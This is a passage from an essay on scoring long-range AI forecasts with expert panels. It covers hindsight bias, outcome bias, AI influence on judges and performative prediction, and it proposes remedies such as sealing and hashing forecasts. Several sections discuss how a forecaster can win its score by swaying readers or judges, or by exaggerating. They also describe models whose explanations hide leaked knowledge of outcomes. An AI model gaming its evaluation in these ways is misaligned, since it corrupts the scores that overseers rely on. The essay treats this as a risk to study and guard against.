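The evidence on experts is mixed. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, reports that a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, while one from 2004, which defined expertise more strictly, found no difference. *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016) reports that expertise can increase the bias. In one of its experiments, people read an essay about baseball and then tried to answer questions as if they hadn't read it. Those who already knew more about baseball were worse at this.

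Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise helps against hindsight bias only in fields with clear and frequent feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and can adjust. Political experts get feedback that is rarer and harder to interpret. Experts on the long-range future of AI get even less, since a ten-year forecast comes due only a few times in a career, so I don't expect their expertise to protect them.

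### Good decisions with bad results

A related error, outcome bias, affects how people rate decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

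The students knew about the 8% risk in both cases, so they didn't have to guess how dangerous the operation had looked beforehand. They still thought worse of the same decision when it turned out badly.

The original sample was tiny, and each student saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Ratings of successful and failed decisions differed by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision, the difference was still 0.64. A judge's sincere promise to disregard the outcome therefore offers little protection against this bias.

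Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision. If nobody knows what a physician knew, a patient's death is some reason to suspect that the physician missed a warning sign. Storing everything the AI forecaster read and wrote largely removes this reason for judging a decision by its result, because the judges can then look for missed warnings directly.

### Four questions for the same panel

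Suppose that in 2026 an AI forecasts a 20% chance that a cargo ship will cross the Atlantic with nobody on board by the end of 2031, and that nobody could have improved on this forecast with the evidence available in 2026. A ship makes the crossing in 2031, and a panel meets the following year.

Suppose a sound forecast made in 2026 gave an event a 20% chance, and the event happened. If the organiser asks the panel only whether it happened, the panel says yes and the Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The score is poor because of bad luck, which evens out over many questions. The judges don't have to imagine what 2026 was like, so hindsight has little chance to mislead them.

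Judges can still get the facts wrong. Fischhoff and Beyth noticed that their students often disagreed with each other, and with press reports, about what had happened on Nixon's trips. Judges should therefore check the records instead of relying on memory. Some questions about what happened also depend on what was expected. "Was AI progress surprisingly fast?" is an obvious example, and whether mathematicians would have found a proof without AI is a less obvious one. Once a proof exists, it may seem that it was coming anyway, so the judges could give AI too little credit.

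The organiser might instead ask the judges whether 20% was a reasonable forecast at the time, as Gooen's proposal to score forecasts against after-the-fact probabilities requires. If hindsight bias affects the judges as much as it affected Fischhoff's students, they will decide the right figure was about 31%, mark the system down for being too low, and give a perfect score to a rival that forecast 31% for no good reason.

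A small increase can be legitimate. Suppose a judge had thought it equally likely that the true chance was 10% or 30%. The ship is three times as likely to cross if the true chance is 30%, so after seeing it cross, the judge should favour 30% by three to one, which gives an estimate of 25%. But that is an increase of 5 points, not 11, and a judge with good reason to be sure of 20% shouldn't raise the estimate at all.

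Over many questions, some of the damage may cancel out. If judges always move the same fraction of the way from the sound probability towards what happened, then for events with a sound probability of 20%, they might say about 31% when the event happens and 17% when it doesn't. Since 20% of these events happen, the average is still 20%. Honest forecasts are then still the best strategy, and the bias only brings back some of the luck that the method was supposed to remove.

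The Nixon study suggests that judges react less to events that don't happen. If they add 11 points after a yes and subtract nothing after a no, their average estimate is 22%, which slightly rewards exaggeration. The result is much worse if the organiser convenes a panel only when something dramatic has happened, because almost every forecast will then look too low.

Judges may also misremember when the evidence appeared. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched or read about a short sequence of events and kept estimating how it would end. Afterwards, they accurately recalled how their confidence had grown, but dated each increase too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the same may not happen over years. If it does, a judge might remember that crewless ships looked imminent in 2026 when they only began to look that way in 2029.

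The organiser may also want to ask the judges how hard the forecast was, to compare systems that answered different questions. But the judges would have to work out what other people expected in 2026, which is close to what Fischhoff's third group of students failed to do. After the crossing, 20% will look like a failure on an easy question. The organiser can instead put the same question to several other forecasters in 2026 and use their average score to measure difficulty.

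Finally, the organiser could ask whether the system's reasoning was good. This is probably the riskiest question, because hindsight bias and outcome bias both affect the answer. Suppose that in 2026 the system sensibly gave a lot of weight to insurers' refusal to cover ships without crews, but the insurers unexpectedly changed their minds in 2030. The judges of 2032 know that insurance didn't stop the ship, so they may call that reasoning a blunder, much as students who thought the British had won saw more significance in the officers' caution.

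### What later historians considered important

On some questions, judges ought to use what they know of later events. The importance of an AI advance, for example, depends on what it led to. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an observer who knew everything about the past and present couldn't tell which current events future historians would find significant.

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested this idea on 1.95 million cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. They estimated how important each cable seemed at the time by combining 22 of its labels, such as its secrecy level and whether it was marked for the president's attention. They judged what seemed important later by checking whether government historians had included the cable in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official collection compiled decades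 afterwards. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand.

Risi and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on the cables up to 1978, using their labels, text and other details, together with the historians' choices. They then tested it on the roughly 322,000 cables from 1979, 168 of which were in the collection.

| | Score based on the labels | Trained model |
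|---|---|---|
| Cables predicted to be in the collection | 770 | 200 |
| Correct predictions | 17 | 27 |
| Cables in the collection that it missed | 151 | 141 |

The labels did contain information, since 770 cables picked at random would probably have included none of the 168. But 98% of the cables picked using the labels were not in the collection, and this method missed 90% of those that were. The trained model did better, though it still missed most of the cables the historians chose. Of its 173 wrong picks, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones, so the historians may have had no room for them.

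One of those cables was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and labelled as administrative, and the model gave it the second-lowest score in the collection. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

The historians who included that cable had learned what came afterwards and had different concerns from the diplomats of 1979, but that isn't hindsight bias. A panel in 2036 will also have its own concerns, and a panel in 2056 might make a different list of the AI advances that mattered in 2026. A system scored on such a list has to predict what experts will care about as well as what AI will do. An organiser who wants to test only predictions about AI could ask about specific effects instead, such as how many later proofs used a method.

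The study probably exaggerates how badly people in the 1970s judged importance. Nobody asked the diplomats which cables historians would want, and a label such as "secret" also reflects how sensitive a message was. Risi and colleagues ask how far scholars would agree on which records are historic, but they couldn't answer this because there was only one official collection. If a second team of historians had chosen a very different set of cables, much of the apparent failure to predict history would be disagreement among historians.

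Later experts can also be wrong about the facts. *Predicting The Past* (2026) gives the example of Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the issue was effectively settled in 1940, but recently discovered archival documents show that it caused diplomatic tension for decades. A panel on AI might have to rely on what companies have published, and internal records that come out later could overturn its verdict.

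### Which remedies work

The best-known remedy is to have judges explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right, which reduced their hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it. Before it rates the 20% forecast, a panel could likewise write down how the crewless ship might have failed to cross by 2031.

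The judges shouldn't have to list too many ways the outcome could have been different. In several studies, people who had to think of ten explanations for a different result found it difficult, concluded that a different result had been unlikely, and showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three.

Thinking "she would have won if she had trained harder" can increase hindsight bias, because it supplies a neat reason why she lost. "The system would have got it right if it had read the port regulations" is therefore the wrong exercise for a judge, and "a collision in 2029 could have led to a ban" is a better one.

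Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. That average may include weaker methods, such as just warning people about the bias. Even so, an organiser shouldn't assume that a writing exercise will remove the bias.

Another remedy is for people to record their expectations in advance and for someone to keep the written numbers and look at them later. Writing them down does little for memory by itself. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips what they would have said, and these students showed about the same bias as those who had written down their probabilities.

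An organiser could therefore collect probabilities from a group of experts on the day the machine forecaster answers. If their median for the crewless ship was 15%, nobody in 2032 can claim that everyone saw it coming. Experts should also record their reasons, which would show what evidence they had and what they made of it. This works only for questions that the experts answered at the time, but an organiser who has already stored a list of questions for a machine can easily send some of them to people too. (Showing the old numbers to the judges may anchor them, so it may be better to use the record in place of a verdict.)

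The most direct remedy is to give judges only the material that existed when the forecast was made, which is essentially what Fischhoff did with the group who didn't know how the war ended. This relies on judges not knowing the outcome, but they can know that the matter has been settled. Fischhoff mentions five other experiments in which people gave the same probabilities whether they thought an event was in the past or in the future.

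An organiser won't find judges who don't know the outcome of a famous event. Every mathematician hears about the proof of a famous conjecture, for example. But a machine forecaster can answer thousands of questions, most of them obscure. Plenty of intelligent people in 2032 might not know whether a crewless ship had crossed the Atlantic. The organiser could give them the evidence from 2026, mix events that happened with events that didn't, and drop anyone who recognises the answer. The judges will still know a lot about the years in between, including how much AI has improved, so some hindsight bias will remain.

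It would be simpler to have a panel judge the forecast in 2026, in the week the organiser stores it. The panel could rate the system's reasoning and say whether 20% was a sensible forecast. These judges can't have hindsight bias because the outcome is still unknown. They may share the system's blind spots, but with their ratings already made, the 2032 panel would only have to say whether the ship crossed, the question it can answer best.

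If judges do have to look back, the organiser should be careful how the evidence is presented. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment on road accidents in which a computer animation more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. They also report that the bias grows when events make a good story. An AI system preparing the evidence for a panel will probably turn it into a good story, so the organiser should ask for dated documents and tables instead.

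### Would AI judges be any better?

A language model has no pride to bias its judgment, but its training data may include the outcome. If so, it has to answer as if the outcome were unavailable, the same difficulty that Fischhoff's second group of students faced.

Research on forecasting suggests that models have difficulty setting aside what they know about later events. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, tested whether a model could "forecast" the past without using such knowledge. They told models to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002 except a few statistics supplied in the prompt. In one prompt, they gave the date as May 2005, listed the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. In a second prompt, they kept the statistics and the 2002 limit but changed the date to February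 2030.

A model that followed the instruction should have given similar answers to both prompts, since it had the same information each time. None of the models passed this test. Eliseev and Seleznev conclude that knowledge of what happened affected the forecasts. They add that passing wouldn't have proved that a model was free of the problem.

The model's explanation may not reveal the leak. In one example, Kimi K2's explanation included a statement that it was using only what was known by May 2002, and reasoning based on how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. The model predicted a rate of 5% for May 2006, which was correct. One correct answer doesn't prove that the model recalled the rate, but a judge could not have told from the explanation whether it had.

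These models were available by January 2026, and newer ones may be better at following such instructions. They were also tested on making forecasts rather than judging someone else's. But deciding whether a forecast of 20% was reasonable in 2026 requires the same ability to set later knowledge aside, so an organiser shouldn't assume that a model has it.

AI judges have an advantage over human experts because an old model doesn't learn about new events. An organiser could keep a copy of a model from 2026 and ask it in 2032 to rate forecasts using documents from 2026. The model would have no hindsight if it couldn't search the web. The organiser would need a model with downloadable weights, since companies withdraw their older models. This judge would also be six years out of date and would probably share many of the forecaster's misconceptions.

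Researchers have also trained models whose knowledge stops at a chosen year, so a newer design could judge an older forecast. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, these models are expensive to train, and the existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. At that size, they are probably too weak to assess a long argument about shipping insurance.

An organiser can measure hindsight bias more easily in an AI judge than in a person. If an event happened after a model's training data ends, the organiser can repeat Fischhoff's first experiment on the disputed forecast. The organiser gives one copy of the model the evidence alone, a second copy the evidence and a report that the ship crossed, and a third the evidence and a report that it didn't. If the first copy's verdict is that the forecast should have been about 20% and the second's is 35%, learning the outcome raised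 the figure by about 15 percentage points, and the organiser can use the first verdict.

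## When the forecast has influenced its judges

Judges in 2036 will know the outcome, and they may also know what the forecaster said. A forecast that made headlines in 2026 could have influenced experts' views on the question over the ten years before they judge it. Exposure means a judge's earlier contact with the forecast, whether she read it herself or picked up its claims from colleagues who had.

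Suppose that in 2026 a machine forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI tutors will be essential to secondary schools by the end of 2035, and newspapers report it widely. The forecast could affect the verdict in four ways:

- A judge remembers the 80% and starts from it when she weighs the evidence, which psychologists call anchoring.
- Researchers cite the forecast so often that their whole field comes to expect AI tutors to be essential, including judges who never read it.
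- The judges use AI systems related to the forecaster to research the question or write the verdict.
- Education ministries believe the forecast, train fewer teachers and buy tutoring software, so that by 2035 schools can't manage without it.

Anchoring, a changed consensus and help from a related AI can all corrupt the verdict, because they can change it from no to yes without any change in the schools. But when ministries act on the forecast, the schools do change, and a panel that then says yes is right, even though the forecast helped bring about what it predicted.

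Judges can also change their minds for good reasons. If the forecaster said in 2026 that a shortage of physics teachers would leave schools with no alternative, and the judges have confirmed this, they should take it into account. But a judge who was merely swayed by the forecast's number will also say that the evidence convinced her.

### A small pull can flip the verdict

Let v be the share of yes votes that an unexposed panel would have given, and r the forecast. If exposure pulls the vote a fraction k of the way towards the forecast, the new share is

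v + k(r − v).

Suppose an unexposed panel would have voted 40% yes, the forecast was 80% and k is 0.3. Exposure to the forecast raises the vote to 0.4 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 52%, a majority. The table shows how this changes the Brier scores of that forecast and of a rival forecast of 30% that nobody read.

| | Unexposed panel | Exposed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 40% | 52% |
| Majority verdict | No | Yes |
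| Score of the forecast that people read (80%) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Score of the unread rival (30%) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The rival was much closer to what uninfluenced experts would have said, but it looks twelve times worse. In this example, any k above 0.25 reverses the ranking.

If the organiser scores forecasts against the share of yes votes instead of the majority, the rival stays ahead, with a squared error of 0.048 against the popular forecast's 0.078. But exposure still multiplies the popular forecast's squared error by (1 − k)², or 0.49, even though the forecast itself is no better.

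Under majority vote, an influential forecaster can practically determine its own verdict. With the same panel and the same k, a forecast of 100% produces 58% yes votes and a forecast of 0% produces 28%, so either one gets a perfect score. This holds whenever the unexposed vote would have been between 29% and 71%, which probably covers most questions that are hard enough to need a panel. Even if the system doesn't intend to influence the panel, a developer who keeps whichever models score best will end up favouring confident forecasts that many people read.

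The number k is the share of judges who read the forecast, multiplied by how far it moved their verdicts toward its prediction. If 60% of the judges read it and it moved each of their verdicts halfway, k is 0.3. If experts distrust AI and lean away from its predictions, k can be negative.

### How far AI advice moves people

Nobody has measured k for a panel that met years after a forecast. Most experiments so far have tested people who received AI advice minutes before they answered, and the advice often shifted their answers substantially.

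In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts about running a city, see numerical advice and then revise their forecasts. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, their first judgment kept only about a third of the weight in their final answer, so the two systems together had a k, as defined above, of about two thirds. But these people were playing an online game and had no reason to trust their first guess, whereas an expert on schools has spent years forming her judgment.

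Trust in the AI matters too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants with help from an AI estimated the probability that people in photographs were over 21. Participants who rated the AI as 20 points more accurate gave it about 7 percentage points more weight, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own view gave it about 6 points less. These are correlations, but they suggest that k grows with a forecaster's reputation. A system that built its reputation on short-range questions, such as next month's interest rates, may then have the most influence over verdicts that nobody can check.

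Expertise reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

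Training in how to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average and the other 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The other group received correct advice, so some of the gap may come from the help it got rather than from harm the errors did.

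These studies are a reasonable guide to what might happen if a judge in 2036 asks an AI for its opinion just before she votes, but a much weaker guide to how she might be influenced by having read "80%" in a newspaper ten years earlier. Experiments on writing with AI are a little more relevant to the second case, because they measure whether the influence lasts beyond the task. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that favoured one side, which shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

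Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift. An organiser therefore can't rely on judges to report whether an AI has influenced them. But the surveys came straight after the writing, so they don't show whether the shift lasts a month, let alone ten years.

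The best evidence on whether AI forecasts change a whole community's views comes from Metaculus. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He checked whether the community's forecasts moved towards three AI models' answers between just before the launch and about three months later. They did, but the true outcomes lay in the same direction, so people may simply have been learning from the news. After allowing for that, Spiro found that the community had moved 2.3% of the remaining distance towards the models' answers (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

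That figure is close to an estimate of k, and is far below 0.3. If k were 0.07, an 80% forecast could flip a majority only if the unexposed vote was already almost 48% yes. But Spiro's study covers three months when hardly anyone had used a chatbot for forecasting, and Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer. The models were also from 2025, so forecasters in early 2023 couldn't have consulted them. And the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. The study gives no reason to think k will still be small after ten years in which most experts use AI every day.

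### When AI suggestions become the answer key

The risk is greatest when the judges use the forecaster, or a similar system, to produce the verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed experimentally in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* how this can affect a score.

The experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Crowdworkers decided which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each excerpt. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and could reject them. Across all versions of the experiment, 410 people took part.

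Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human answers using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama scored 0.44 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen Llama's suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came from the change in the human answers.

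A majority of annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, and with 81–87% when they saw them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. In one version, the researchers told annotators that the suggestions came from an AI, and most still accepted them. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident than those who worked alone, but they were no faster.

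The meaning of the labels also seems to have changed. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone had based a decision about vaccination on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Schroeder and colleagues think the model may have used a different definition of such labels, which the annotators then adopted. A panel could likewise adopt an AI's definition of "essential". For example, if the judges ask an AI to list the ways schools depend on AI tutors, and it counts every school where pupils use one for homework, the judges may count those schools too.

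Like a panel's task, this one was subjective, with no ground truth to check answers against. But the crowdworkers had about a minute per excerpt and no special knowledge of the subject. Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts might resist the AI's suggestions more, and judges with a month to examine the evidence probably would. However, a panel's AI will write whole reports with sources and arguments, which are harder to disagree with than a list of tags.

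The assisted answers weren't necessarily worse. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and crowdworkers with the human coders of 14 research papers. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.20. A crowdworker who moves towards the AI's answer may therefore be moving towards a careful coder's answer.

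Forecasters benefit from AI advice too. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Those with a strong AI assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. One of the strong assistants helped even though it was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. One unusual question affected the results a lot. Without it, the overconfident assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other by 41%.

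So an organiser who bans AI from the panel may get less accurate verdicts. But allowing AI can make the scoring unfair even if it makes the verdicts more accurate on average. If the judges' AI shares the forecaster's mistakes, it will improve the verdicts on questions the forecaster got right and repeat the error on questions the forecaster got wrong. Using a different company's system helps less than one might expect. On 568 Metaculus questions, Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

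### What medicine does about the same problem

Doctors call this incorporation bias. It occurs when a medical panel helping to check a test sees the test's result and relies on it in reaching a verdict, which makes the panel more likely to agree with the test.

Suppose the panel copies the test's result in a fifth of cases and is right in all the others. A test that is right 90% of the time will appear right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 100% = 92% of cases. A worthless test that is right half the time will appear right in 60% of cases. Copying helps the least accurate tests most, and the same would be true of forecasters.

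*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a subtler problem called diagnostic review bias, in which someone who knows the test was positive searches harder for signs of disease. Similarly, a judge who knows the forecast was 80% might look harder for schools that depend on AI tutors than for schools that don't, even if the forecast isn't in her file.

The obvious remedy is to hide the test result from the panel, but medical researchers often don't. Of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 53 reported whether the panel had seen all the information. The panel had seen everything in 21 of those, and the researchers withheld the test they were evaluating in only 23. Researchers may have a good reason to show the panel the test result, because a panel without it can misdiagnose patients whom the test would have identified.

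A compromise is to have the panel make a diagnosis without the test result, then reveal it and let the panel decide again. The difference shows how much the test influenced the panel. Only two of the studies did this. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a trial of two kinds of scan for a bowel disease, rejects the approach as impractical on that scale. *Streamlining staging of lung and colorectal cancer with whole body MRI* plans instead to record the findings of every scan, so that the researchers can estimate the bias later.

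The choice is easier for a forecasting panel. A scan is often the best evidence of whether a patient has the disease, so hiding it does real harm. But judges in 2035 can look at the schools themselves, and a forecast from 2026 is very poor evidence of what those schools are like, so the judges lose almost nothing if the organiser hides the forecast. If the forecaster's reasoning contains a useful fact, the organiser can put that fact in the file without the forecast.

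### When people act on the forecast

Hiding a forecast from the judges does not undo its effect on events if, for example, a ministry has already acted on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

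Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prediction a forecaster might aim for. A performatively stable prediction is the best response to the outcomes it brings about, so the forecaster sees no reason to revise it. A performatively optimal prediction gets the best possible score, given its own influence on the outcomes. They use the example of a biased coin to show that the two can differ.

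Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% matches the chance it produces and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. A forecast of 83% raises the chance to only about 77%, but its expected score is slightly better, at 0.183, because the event is closer to certain and therefore easier to predict. The Brier score thus rewards some exaggeration over complete honesty, even if the panel makes no mistakes.

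Some questions have more than one accurate answer because the forecast affects the outcome. A forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run may be accurate if it keeps depositors calm, and a forecast of 90% may also be accurate if it sends them to withdraw their money. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that a forecaster who picks one of several such answers is acting on the world as well as describing it. If a run followed, a panel could confirm only that it happened. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such settings, however strongly they influence people, but adds that they are often undesirable.

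Warnings have the opposite problem, because they can prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will fall ill in order to prevent the illness. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that hackers will use AI to cause a week-long blackout by 2031. Grid operators respond by repairing security flaws, and there is no blackout. The panel correctly decides that the event did not happen, and the system scores 0.36, while a rival that gave a 5% chance scores 0.0025. An organiser could ask the panel whether the blackout would have happened without the warning, but then the judges would again have to answer a counterfactual question.

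The organiser should at least ask the judges whether anyone acted on the forecast, and report results separately for the questions where they say someone did. Most forecasts are too obscure for this to matter, but a forecast by a leading AI system about AI policy, investment or employment may be well known enough to affect what people do.

### Sealing the forecast

The surest way to keep a forecast from influencing anybody is not to publish it. To prove later that they didn't change it, the organiser can run the file of forecasts through a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. They publish the string in 2026 and the file in 2036. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. Changing a single digit in the file would give a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

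If the file contained only one forecast in whole percentages, a reader could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible answers and see which one matched. The organiser should therefore add a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint. They should also use one fingerprint for the whole batch, since separate fingerprints would let them reveal only the successful forecasts. Several institutions need to hold copies of the file, because the fingerprint is useless if the file is lost.

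People can't use a sealed forecast, so the organiser could seal a random tenth and publish the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed something similar to stop a powerful AI from manipulating its readers. Their scheme occasionally hides an answer from everyone, at random, and an automatic system scores it against what happens. Otherwise, people read the answer and the AI gets no score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as switching between a "reward mode" and a "read mode". A system scored only on unread answers can't raise its score by influencing its readers, including future judges.

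However, sealed and published forecasts don't quite measure the same thing. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, scoring it only on predictions that nobody read. When people did read a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the right unread prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that unread predictions describe what would happen if nobody had asked for a prediction.

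A bigger practical problem is that people may still be able to ask the model the same question after its forecast is sealed. If the forecaster is a public chatbot, millions of people can ask it about AI tutors and get roughly the same 80%. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that their scheme fails if people hide one system's answer and put the question to another. An organiser can seal the output of an unreleased model or an unusual pipeline fairly well, but not the opinions that the model or pipeline shares with every other system on the market.

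### Protecting the judges

Blinding means keeping judges from knowing which forecast, or whose forecast, their verdict will score. It takes little effort and stops judges from favouring a particular company or punishing one they dislike. The organiser can mix the questions with others that aren't used to score any forecast. But blinding can't remove a judge's memory of a well-known forecast. After the vote, the organiser could ask each judge to guess what the system had forecast. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has probably failed.

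Choosing judges with little exposure to the forecast conflicts with choosing good ones. Anyone who has spent the decade studying AI in schools will have read the main forecasts about it. An expert in school management who doesn't follow AI might be less exposed, but she would also know less and might be easier to sway once she saw an AI's analysis, as the less experienced radiologists were. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. It might be better to keep the experts, add a few low-exposure judges, and compare how the two groups vote. Exposure would be only one possible explanation for any difference, since the groups would also differ in knowledge.

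AI help during the judging is easier to control, because each judge can write down a verdict and reasons before using any AI and revise them afterwards. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this approach on 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some physicians saw the AI's diagnosis first, and others recorded their own first. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant overall, but those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

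If a panel writes its verdict before consulting an AI, it gains a record of its unaided judgment, which is the main advantage of this order. Such a record let Everett and colleagues see that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians consulted the AI. A panel's organiser could likewise publish the votes from before and after AI help. Without an answer key, readers couldn't tell which vote was better, but they could see whether a forecaster won only with the AI's help.

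In the same trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, even when the physician had already typed in an opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered before the physician and 48% of the time when it answered after. It seems to have repeated what it had read. A judge who tells an AI that she is inclined to vote yes may therefore get a confident report that supports her, and mistake it for an independent opinion. She should ask for the evidence without revealing her view.

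Judges should also keep the full record of their AI use, including the model, the prompts, the answers and when they asked, and should tell the organiser if an AI drafted their reasons. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people edited an AI-written paragraph until it expressed their own view on a political question. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs came from an AI formed systematically different impressions of the writers from these paragraphs than from ones the same people had written themselves. An organiser who wants to know why a panel disagreed would do better with three sentences that each judge wrote without AI, even if they are clumsy.

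### Measuring the effect

The organiser can estimate k directly by publishing a random selection of a model's forecasts and sealing the rest. Suppose the forecasts and the panel's share of yes votes differ by an average of 20 percentage points on the sealed questions and 14 points on the published ones. Publication has then shrunk the gap by 30%, so k is about 0.3.

If published forecasts score better than sealed ones, they may have swayed the judges, or people may have acted on them and changed the facts. Questions with ground truth can help separate these explanations, because nobody's opinion affects a published count of teachers. If publication improves scores on such questions, people have probably acted on the forecasts. If it improves scores much more on the panel's questions, the extra improvement probably comes from the judges. The organiser should also seal or publish whole topics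 at a time, because anyone who has read a model's public forecasts about primary schools can guess its sealed forecasts about secondary schools.

An organiser who knows k can correct for the forecast's influence. The unexposed vote would have been (vote − k × forecast) / (1 − k), which in the first example is (0.52 − 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.7 = 40%. Even a rough estimate of k can be useful. If 52% of an exposed panel says yes to an 80% forecast, an unexposed panel would have said no for any k above about 0.07. If 75% says yes, k would have to exceed 0.83 to reverse the verdict. The organiser can publish this threshold with each verdict so that readers can decide whether that much influence is plausible.

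The correction works badly if only some judges have seen the forecast and the organiser doesn't know which ones. Liu and Sinchaisri prove a similar result about a human adviser whose client may also have asked an AI. The adviser can adjust the advice to cancel out the AI's influence, and this works perfectly if the client always consults the AI or never does. If the client only sometimes consults it, no single adjustment fits both cases. This is another reason to record which forecasts each judge has seen and which AI systems they have used.

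### After ten years of working with AI

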